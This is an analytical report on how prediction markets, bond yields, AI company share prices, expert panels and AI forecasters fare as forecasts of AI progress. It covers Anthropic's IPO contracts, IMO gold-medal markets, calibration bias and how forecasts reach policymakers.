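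A further test compared ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio changed for longer maturities, though the evidence was marginal for some of them. Something besides extinction risk, such as lower expected inflation, was probably also affecting yields.

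Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this work with the answer "No". The 2026 abstract, however, suggests that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because AI model releases move bond prices at all.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. When he combined the two types, the effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's date earlier and those that moved it later, although his sample and method differ from Andrews and Farboodi's.

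Real interest rates are therefore a poor gauge of changes in the outlook for AI. A rise of one percentage point could mean that investors expect a boom, a catastrophe or more government borrowing, and a fall does not show that they expect no major change from AI. Low rates are still some evidence that investors as a whole do not expect everyone to be rich or dead within five years, because that belief should raise rates a lot. This evidence is weaker if Maresca's later model is right.

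### Prices of AI companies

Share prices are easier to follow. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, cryptocurrency traders bet on the company's value. Ventuals offered a perpetual future, a contract that has no end date and lets traders gain or lose money as its price moves. When that price is above an outside estimate of the company's value, traders betting on a rise make regular payments to those betting on a fall.

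These prices can show how traders judge a piece of news. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and many people expected serious damage to the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's valuation on Ventuals fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Traders had apparently decided that the declaration would do the company little harm. That is useful to a customer or supplier, but it concerns one firm's prospects, not AI as a whole.

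The valuation itself was less reliable. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* reports that Ventuals' traders once valued the company at $1.06 trillion when the outside estimate was $934 billion. Over 48 hours, people betting on a rise paid those betting on a fall more than 15% of the value of their positions, or more than $1,500 on a $10,000 bet. Such a large reward would normally attract enough people to close the gap, but the exchange capped total outstanding bets, which stood at only about $7.5 million, and nobody could exchange the contract for real shares.

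A bad outside estimate can also distort the contract's price. In May, Ventuals' contract on SpaceX fell by about 45% after a supplier sent faulty data, according to CryptoPotato's *Hypercall to Open Anthropic Options on Hyperliquid November 9*. The exchange then closed more than $1.5 million of bets on a rise because the traders' deposits no longer covered their losses. The fall had nothing to do with SpaceX, so it would have misled anyone who read the price as a forecast.

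Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which allowed a direct comparison with a rival contract run by Trade.xyz:

| 19 November | Price |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sale price | $83 |
| Trade.xyz contract at 8:40 a.m. | $103.67 |
| Trade.xyz contract just before shares began trading | About $111 |
| First trade on Nasdaq | $111.50 |
| Close on Nasdaq | $97.17 |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Perpetual Futures On Hyperliquid Signals 25% Pop Above $83 IPO Price* reports the morning price, and Coin Insider's *Hyperliquid's Anthropic Futures Market Records $1.7 Billion in Trading* reports the last-minute price and the close. The last-minute price matched the opening price, but traders could already see roughly where the share would open, because Nasdaq publishes an indicative price in the minutes before a new share starts trading. The morning price was a better test of foresight,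 and it was 7% below the opening price and 7% above the close.

Polymarket's traders bet on ranges instead. Before the sale, the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and an 18% chance of the next range up. The sale price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the closing price implied roughly $1.76 trillion, close to the $1.75 trillion boundary. If the contract settled on that closing price, the rule for counting shares could have decided which range won.

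The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) expects the shares to become a benchmark for the AI industry. They will be much harder to misprice than Ventuals' contract, because far more money trades in them and investors own part of a real business. But the price reflects both how powerful investors expect AI to become and how much of the profit they expect Anthropic to keep. A value of $1.5 trillion fits a 10% chance that the company will be worth $10.5 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $500 billion. It also fits an even chance of $2.5 trillion or $500 billion. These two sets of beliefs have very different implications for a government.

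Investors may also pay extra for AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people accept a high price for these shares because they fear that AI will take away their income. AI agents generated everything in the paper except its preface, so it is best treated as an illustration of the idea. If the effect is real, a rising share price could reflect growing fear of AI as well as growing confidence in it.

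The risk of extinction is missing from share prices for the same reason it is missing from event contracts. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth could even lower AI share prices by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several AI laboratories, moved consistently around the model releases. A regulator watching Anthropic's shares would also have to remember that a rule making AI safer could reduce the company's profits and therefore its share price.

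## Checking the price against outcomes and other forecasts

Anyone who relies on the price of an AI contract needs to know how to read it and how accurate such prices have been. Reading the price takes a few minutes, but its accuracy is much harder to judge because few AI markets have settled and hardly anyone has scored those that have.

### Four steps for reading a price

1. Take the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The last trade may be several days old.
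2. Look at the spread and at how many contracts people are offering. If buyers bid 55 cents and sellers ask 85, traders who put the chance at 60% or 80% will both stay out, so the midpoint of 70 is only a rough guide. Then work out what it would cost to move the price by five points. If the answer is $20, one person may have set the price.
3. If the market lists several outcomes and only one can win, add up the midpoints. When they come to more than 100%, divide each by the total.
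4. Correct for any bias that researchers have measured on similar questions.

For the third step, suppose the midpoints in a "best AI model" market are 77 cents for Google, 22 for Anthropic, and 5.5 each for OpenAI and "any other company". They add up to 110, and dividing each by 1.1 gives 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* uses the same method to remove bookmakers' margins and the effect of PredictIt's fees.

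Rescaling works only if the list covers every possibility. None of the models on Kalshi's July 2026 list won, so a reader who rescaled those prices would have given the losing models a combined probability of 100%. It also helps to remove outcomes with no chance before rescaling. Twenty such companies at 1 cent each would raise the total from 100 to 120, and rescaling would cut the favourite's price by a sixth.

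### Favourites and long shots

Racing bettors tend to pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. In a prediction market with this bias, contracts at 10 cents pay out less than 10% of the time and contracts at 90 cents pay out more than 90% of the time. The bias may arise because bettors enjoy long odds or misjudge small probabilities. On questions that resolve far in the future, tying up traders' money until then can have the same effect.

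Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the bias in 353 million trades across 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The method compares the odds implied by the price, p/(1 − p), with how often the events happened:

true odds = eᵃ × (market odds)ᵇ

Here *a* captures a general tilt towards yes or no. If *a* is zero, prices are calibrated when *b* is 1. They are too close to 50% when *b* is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. The table gives *b* for Kalshi at four distances from the close of trading. The last column applies it to a 70-cent contract more than a month ahead, ignoring *a*:

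| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to a week | Over a month | What 70¢ means over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 69% |

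Political prices stand out for being too close to 50 cents. A 70-cent political contract less than a week from its close has odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. A 10-cent contract at the same point implies about 2%. Political prices on Polymarket err in the same direction. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions keep these prices near the middle, but the data can't confirm it. In the last few hours of weather markets, prices are instead too extreme, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast.

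On Kalshi, large political trades took place at prices further from the true odds than small ones did, with *b* at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le didn't find a reliable difference on Polymarket.

Technology doesn't appear in the table. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into only these six subjects, and technology launches on Polymarket fall into a large "other" group that Le doesn't analyse. Applying the correction for the most similar subject to technology would be risky, because Le's model predicted poorly when the bias had to be estimated for a subject missing from its data.

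The number of trades also makes the study look more precise than it is. Thousands of trades on one election all have the same result, and the estimate for large political trades on Kalshi is based on only 850 separate events. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold and roughly half of the variation in *b* turned out to be noise, but the political bias remained.

### Reading a mathematics contract

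Polymarket has a contract on whether an AI will win a gold medal in 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. The contract runs until 31 December. In the middle of the year, Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed the latest trades at 82 cents, with $6,000 in volume, 99 traders and $1,596 in liquidity.

The 82-cent price is a poor guide. Another copy of the listing on Struct shows trades at 60 to 83 cents within about five days. One buyer spent roughly $20 on all 26 contracts available at 71 cents and one or two more at 83 cents. The next day somebody sold five contracts for 60 cents each. Taking 60 cents as the bid and 83 cents as the ask gives a midpoint of 71.5 cents, close to the 73 cents in Orrery's *The market moved*.

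A yes-or-no contract needs no rescaling. To adjust for the bias, the best a reader can do is try the full range of *b* in Le's table. More than a month ahead, *b* runs from 0.96 to 1.74, so a price of 71.5 cents could mean a probability anywhere from 71% to 83%.

The contract names two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, and pays if either shows that an AI has won. So a careful reader would conclude that a handful of traders put the chance of a payout between 60% and 85%. The chance that an AI would solve enough problems for a gold medal could be much higher, as the previous year's contest showed.

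### Gold in 2025

Shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. That month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached one. IMO officials graded Google's answers, according to a statement reprinted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI.

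The best price history comes from Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. Six copies of the page survive. None has a date, but the number of traders puts them in order:

| Copy | Traders so far | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 69% |
| Second | 206 | 51% |
| Third | 216 | 52% |
| Fourth | 294 | 44% |
| Fifth | 318 | 38% |
| Sixth | 329 | 43% |

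The price fell as more people traded, and then the event happened. The forecast may still have been good, because events with a 43% chance happen often. It is also unclear whether insiders could have corrected the price much earlier. According to a statement in Willison (2025), OpenAI's result surprised even many of the company's own researchers.

Other markets on the same achievement had very different prices, partly because they asked for different things:

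| Market | Price | What had to happen for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 2025 contest | 43% in the last copy | An AI scores gold within the human time limits, and reliable publications report it within a month |
| Manifold, any contest by the end of 2025 | 82% in an undated copy | Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI-safety researchers who had debated the question, acknowledges it |
| Kalshi | About 30¢ around April 2025 | An AI wins the gold medal, verified from the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets |
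| Polymarket | 0.1¢ at the last trades | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize shows that an AI has won |

Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows 929 traders and $1 million in volume on Polymarket, with people paying 99.9 cents to bet against something that contest officials had already certified. The likely explanation is that the Grand Challenge called for developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the contest, as Yudkowsky noted in a 2022 comment reproduced on the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI and Google had entered unreleased models, so traders were probably right that the contract would pay nothing. A newspaper that printed the price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been wrong.

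By contrast, a small Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, resolved its mathematics option to yes. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had $88,019 in volume and rules similar to Polymarket's, so its price of 30 cents may also have reflected traders' doubts about the sources. An accuracy score for either exchange on this event would mostly reflect the terms of its contract.

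### "Best model" markets at different lead times

Prices on the leading AI model cover a longer period. A December 2025 newsletter, The Deep View's *Google to win 2026 AI race*, followed Kalshi's contract on which model would top Arena's ranking at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the clear favourite when trading opened in November 2024. In March 2025, after the release of Grok 3, xAI's Grok was the market's favourite for two weeks, at 35%. Google's Gemini gained slowly after that and passed 91% soon after Gemini 3 came out. In a related market, the chance that a Chinese model would reach first place rose above 40% after the release of DeepSeek-R1 but was about 2% by December.

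Traders therefore seem to have followed the most recent impressive release when the outcome was still far off. That may have been reasonable, since nobody outside the laboratories knew what would come next. But a firm choosing a supplier in March 2025 would have learned little from the price beyond what it could read in the news.

The newsletter also gives prices for several other AI events. Together with two prices from earlier sections, they make a small set with known outcomes:

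| Event | Price | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of August 2025 | About 73%, earlier that month | No | 0.53 |
| OpenAI gives up its non-profit structure | 24%, before the decision | Yes | 0.58 |
| OpenAI launches GPT-6 by the end of June 2026 | 49%, in December 2025 | No | 0.24 |
| Google has October 2026's best model | 70%, in mid-October | Yes | 0.09 |

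The Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This is very weak evidence about AI markets in general, since it covers only four events, and two of them got attention because traders had been wrong. In the same month, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Someone could score prices like these for every month at one, three and six months ahead, but a year of monthly contracts would produce only twelve results.

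None of this evidence, including the larger studies, adequately tests AI markets. Schwarz scored 5,703 settled markets for Asterisk, including some of the dozens on AI, but published no separate result for the AI markets. He found that the accuracy of useful markets improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. He also found too few shared questions to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold or Metaculus, and concluded that the exchanges have not been shown to beat older forecasting methods.

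### Markets against polling models

Supporters of prediction markets therefore tend to point to elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compares prices from the last month of the 2024 US campaign with three models that turn polls into probabilities: Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist's. Kalshi supplied trading data for the study. The table gives the Brier scores:

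| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket | Polling models | Amount traded on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.241 to 0.252 | $168 million |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.046 to 0.053 | $48 million |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 to 0.108 | $10 million |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | $236,000 |

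The study also tests whether trading on the models' forecasts would have been profitable. Each day, an imaginary trader buys whichever side of a Kalshi contract is priced below one model's forecast. In the national race she would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar she staked, depending on the model. In the swing states she would have lost 50 to 83 cents. On Senate contracts she would have lost 7 cents using The Economist's model and gained 5 cents using FiveThirtyEight's.

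The national result depends on one event, so it is less decisive than it looks. Kalshi's price for Donald Trump averaged about 57%, while the models stayed near 50%, and Trump won. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored worse than the models, at about 0.33 to their 0.25, and the imaginary trader buying Harris contracts at about 43 cents would have more than doubled her money. The thirty daily scores all share the same outcome, so they don't solve this problem. The swing states have much the same problem. The Senate races provide more independent evidence, but the markets' lead over FiveThirtyEight there was only 0.004.

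FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than the markets in 20 of the 24 House districts, and a trader who followed its forecasts would have gained 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi opened the district contracts six days before the election, and they attracted an average of less than $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's model also beat both exchanges on which party would control the House, a contract with $424,000 in volume on Kalshi. The study attributes the markets' worse performance to low volume, but cautions that the sample is too small to tell whether low volume or just a bad week was responsible.

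Many AI contracts draw little money, like the markets on House districts and unlike those on the presidential race. Polymarket's 2026 mathematics contract had drawn $6,000 by mid-year, and its contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had drawn $78,000. The monthly "best model" markets attract as much money as the Senate races, but their traders have no polls to start from. The election study shows that a busy market can at least match well-known models that use the same public information, but it can't show that a market would forecast well where nobody has gathered the information yet, which is the main hope for contracts on AI and employment.

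### Expert panels and open surveys

The alternatives to markets have a clearer record on AI, and much of it is poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at the 38 questions that have since settled. The AI questions included three benchmarks, and the table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the results that AI models actually achieved:

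| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. These four errors probably share one cause, a belief that AI would advance more slowly than it did, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. They still show that skill at forecasting wars and elections doesn't automatically carry over to AI. In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky, who followed the field closely, had put the chance of gold at 8% and at least 16%, respectively.

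Comparing the superforecasters' 2.3% with Manifold's 43% would be unfair because Manifold's traders had seen three more years of progress. But FRI says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its current expert panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

A less distinguished group did better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less, and they came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened in 2025:

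| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
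| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Some had expected the company to avoid reporting such a rise, and others had doubted that models could help non-experts much.

A newsletter's readers, with no money at stake, came close on most of the benchmarks, so a subsidised market on next year's scores would add little. They did much worse on revenue and public concern, where they had less data to extrapolate. Questions about adoption, wages and employment are more like these, which suggests that a sponsor's money would do most good there.

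Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub covers some of that ground. Its $35,000 prize pool is less than half of what a sponsor might have to risk on one market, but any forecast of employment in 2030 will take years to score. One settled question about an AI milestone, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), shows the familiar error. It drew only 41 forecasters, who expected an AI to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics in late November 2025. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

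### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are the cheapest source of forecasts to compare with a market price. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A competing system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

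Whether such systems forecast as well as the best people is in dispute. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that superforecasters still beat every AI model on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasts about real events. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101. FRI later announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that few of the questions have settled and that most of those had short horizons.

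Metaculus has tested people and AI systems at the same time. Software that guides an AI model through research improves its forecasts by 5 to 11 points on the site's scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Models improve by about 0.9 points a month without it, so the software adds the equivalent of roughly nine months of progress. Alexander used these figures to estimate that the best systems scored about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for professional forecasters. At 0.9 points a month, the systems would catch up in under six months. In one of the site's seasonal tournaments, with about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. The following season, it was fortieth at an interim count, which shows how much luck affects a contest of that size.

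Most of this evidence concerns politics, finance and world events. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and chose not to give up hope, partly because the question was so unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. The two systems' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because such systems may use the same few models and websites. They may also find the market price online and copy it.

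| | Subsidised market | Expert panel | Metaculus | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Whenever someone trades | At each survey | Whenever forecasters return | On request |
| Explains its answer | No | Sometimes | In comments | Yes |
| Pays for private knowledge | Yes | Very little | A share of a prize | No |
| Record on AI questions | A few cases, no proper test | Underestimated progress | Few settled questions | Tested mostly on other subjects |

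### Three dates for AGI

Published forecast dates for AGI range from 2028 to 2050, but the forecasts partly answer different questions. The first two dates in the table are from Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, and the third is from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Median date | Who gave it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | About 1,800 people on Metaculus | One "weakly general" system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a video game |
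| October 2032 | About 1,900 people on Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car |
| 2050 | FRI's expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |

The first two dates come from the same site and crowds of similar size, so the harder tests probably explain the four-year gap. A system could pass all of those tests and still be worse at the job than a good lawyer or accountant.

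FRI's date is also conditional. The panel's median forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI by FRI's definition will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not must be later.

The two groups disagree about the world, not only about definitions. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, seemingly including physical work. That standard is stricter than FRI's, and the date is twenty years earlier. However, the readers of an AI newsletter aren't a neutral sample of opinion. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the arrival of AGI may involve much less luck than a sports match, so a good enough forecaster could in principle resolve most of the uncertainty.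 If so, research that narrows the range would be worth paying for.

### A fair test

To test whether markets forecast AI better than other methods do, an organiser would have to give every participant the same questions on the same dates and score their forecasts in the same way. An independent group should choose the questions before trading starts, including dull ones, so that nobody can pick famous successes or failures afterwards. Every participant should see the full contract, with its sources and examples, to avoid repeating the confusion over the 2025 Olympiad.

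The organiser should record forecasts on fixed calendar dates, such as the first Monday of each month. Schwarz counted back a set number of days from each market's settlement, which is a sensible way to handle old data but can mislead, because forecasters don't know in advance when a market will settle. Suppose a contract pays out if a model is released by 31 December. If the model comes out on 3 March, the price 30 days before settlement is from early February, when rumours may already be spreading. If it never comes out, that price is from December, when little time is left.

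Panels and AI systems should answer before they see the market price. They could then answer again after seeing it, which would show whether they add anything to the market or the market adds anything to them. To stop the AI systems from looking up the price first, researchers would need to block the exchanges' websites and check the systems' search records. The human forecasters should be current ones, to avoid Good Judgment's objection. Forecasts that combine many answers should also be compared with other combined forecasts, because averaging usually improves accuracy. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it compared a single AI model's forecast with the median of many people.

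For each question, the organiser would subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's, then average the differences across questions. A reliable comparison can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, a panel forecasts 70% and the market price implies 60%. The panel's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question is either 0.07 in its favour or 0.13 against it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the panel's advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser would need about 660 unrelated questions. If the market price implied 50%, about 165 would be enough.

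AI questions are usually related, because one surprising model can settle a dozen at once, so the number of questions needed would be higher. Existing markets could supply some questions cheaply. If a sponsor had to create them all, using an automated market maker with b set to $10,000 and starting prices of 50%, 165 markets would cost at most $1.1 million and 660 at most $4.6 million. The larger test would use nearly half of Fradkin and Karger's $10 million, but a year or two of results from the smaller one could show whether the rest was worth spending.

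## Getting the forecast used

### How a price reaches people who don't trade

Most people who could use a forecast about AI will never open an exchange's website. In late 2025, the exchanges began to reach these people through companies they already use. CNN and CNBC made deals to show Kalshi's prices in their coverage, and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, made a similar deal with Polymarket in January 2026. Google announced that Google Finance and Search would show prices from both exchanges. Kalshi's odds have since become available in ChatGPT too.

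A market price can give a news story information it would otherwise lack. In Asterisk, Schwarz gives an example from June 2025, when President Trump said he might strike Iran's nuclear programme. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and bombers were already on their way.

Journalists have quoted AI markets as well. The Information reported the odds that OpenAI would announce AGI, and the newsletter The Deep View reported falling odds that Congress would pass an AI law. Most of this coverage is for investors and people in the industry. No hearing, regulation or official report seems to use the price of an AI market as evidence about AI. Officials have paid plenty of attention to prediction markets, but mainly because of concerns about insider trading and gambling.

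Policymakers have had other kinds of AI forecasts to consult. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran workshops in which AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters estimated the effects of government policies and of agreements between laboratories. About 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. The workshop report warns that its forecasts have "low to moderate resilience".

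A price on a news ticker rarely comes with a warning like that. In June 2026, Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI at 12%, which a careless caption could have reported as a "12% chance of AGI this year".

### Why it matters that everyone sees the same number

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A price shown on national television is close to common knowledge, but a confidential forecast isn't, even if all the right people read it, because none of them can be sure that the others have.

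Suppose a labour ministry and an education ministry could each spend $2 million preparing for a wave of layoffs. One would pay for trainees and the other for teachers, so neither half of the plan works alone. If the layoffs come and both ministries have prepared, each saves $10 million.

Both ministries receive a private report that puts the chance of layoffs at 30%. If a ministry were sure the other would prepare, it would expect to save $3 million by spending $2 million. But each thinks there is only an even chance that the other has read the report and will act on it. That halves the expected saving to $1.5 million, so neither prepares. A more accurate report that put the chance at 35% would raise the expected saving to only $1.75 million, which still isn't enough. If the original 30% appeared somewhere both were sure to see it, each could reasonably expect the other to prepare, and the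 plan would be worthwhile.

Many decisions about AI depend on what others are expected to do. A laboratory may be willing to delay a release if it expects its rivals to do the same, and a legislator may support a bill if she expects enough colleagues to join her. For them, a moderately accurate public forecast could be more useful than a more accurate private one.

A public mistake also does more damage. If the true chance of layoffs is 15% and the published price is 30%, both ministries will spend $2 million for an expected saving of $1.5 million. They would not have spent that money with the private report.

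### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Schwarz argues in Asterisk that the bottleneck for prediction markets is now distribution. Their supporters had assumed for decades that people would use good forecasts once they existed. His main evidence is Metaculus, whose many well-calibrated forecasts have had little effect on institutions. Metaculus also asked forecasters what would happen if governments adopted particular policies, which is closer to what officials need to know, but officials didn't use those forecasts either.

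Metaculus's experience shows that accuracy alone doesn't get a forecast used. It doesn't show that we already have the forecasts we need, especially about AI. Hardly anyone needs the forecast from "Best AIs this week?", for example, so putting it on television would help few people.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers several explanations for the markets' small effect. News outlets may not have caught on yet. Perhaps few decisions depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. The exchanges may also lack the right questions, such as whether AI will be misaligned or whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Media partnerships address only the first of these problems.

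Schwarz expects chatbots to solve the distribution problem. People already ask them whether a business plan is risky or how a new AI model will affect their work, and any answer contains an implicit forecast. A chatbot can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and discuss issues that no contract could settle. He predicts that readers who compare Claude's answer with Polymarket's will prefer Claude's, "even if it is less accurate". Schwarz runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is probably right that chatbots are more convenient. He acknowledges that developers haven't yet trained them to forecast accurately.

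A chatbot's answer is private, though. Two officials who ask about job losses may word their questions differently and get different numbers, and neither will see what the other was told. The developer may also replace the model a month later. Both officials can look up the same market price, its history and the rules of the contract. If a lobbyist calls the price absurd, an official can ask why he hasn't bet against it, but that challenge is fair only if he may legally trade and the market is liquid enough for the trade to be worthwhile.

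A government could get some of these benefits without a market by publishing an AI system's forecasts on fixed dates, along with the model and instructions used. Everyone would then see the same number. Critics could not profit from correcting it, but for a question that few people want to trade, a published AI forecast would be cheaper and probably better than a price set by a few traders.

Schwarz accepts part of the case for markets. He thinks most decisions rest on norms and social consensus, and that a highly visible market could influence people more than private conversations with chatbots. Large sums attract journalists, whose reports could make probabilities normal in discussions at work.

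Chatbots that quote market prices combine the two approaches, which helps if they also give the contract's terms. But an official who hears 30% on the news and then gets 30% from a chatbot may think two sources agree when both took the number from Kalshi. Nechepurenko raises a related concern about trading systems and news tools all reacting to the same price at once, though he describes this part of his argument as largely speculative.

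### What Federal Reserve economists found

Central banks have long used market prices to judge what investors expect, so they have good benchmarks for testing a new source. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with the surveys and financial contracts that economists already use. Diercks works at the Federal Reserve Board, and Katz and Wright work at universities.

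Kalshi lists a series of contracts with different thresholds for each economic figure. In July 2025, a contract that paid if the Fed's interest rate was above 4% after its December meeting traded at 40 cents, and one that paid if the rate was above 4.25% traded at 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance of a rate above 4% but no higher than 4.25%. Repeating this for every threshold gives a probability for each possible rate.

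The table shows the average size of the errors just before each figure came out, in percentage points. Kalshi's forecast here is the median of the probabilities:

| Figure | Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Kalshi's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Bloomberg's survey of economists | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | Bloomberg's survey | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg's survey | 0.109 | 0.107 |
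| The Fed's interest rate | Interest-rate futures | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates is less impressive than it looks. Its advantage over futures comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when investors were unsure whether the Fed would cut rates by a quarter or half a point and Kalshi's traders correctly favoured half a point. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

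The result for inflation is also modest. The study made 18 comparisons with Bloomberg's survey, using three versions of Kalshi's forecast and two measures of error for each of the three figures. Kalshi was significantly better at the 10% level in three of them, all for headline inflation, but chance alone would produce about two significant differences. It was never significantly worse, so it seems to have roughly matched the professionals. Its forecasts are still useful because its prices change every day, while the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks.

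According to the study, Kalshi's prices may be less reliable for extreme outcomes. Few people trade those contracts, so the prices can be stale. They also tended to overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, perhaps because some buyers wanted insurance. At times they implied a much higher probability of inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy than the surveys did. This is a serious limitation for an AI regulator, who will often care most about extreme outcomes.

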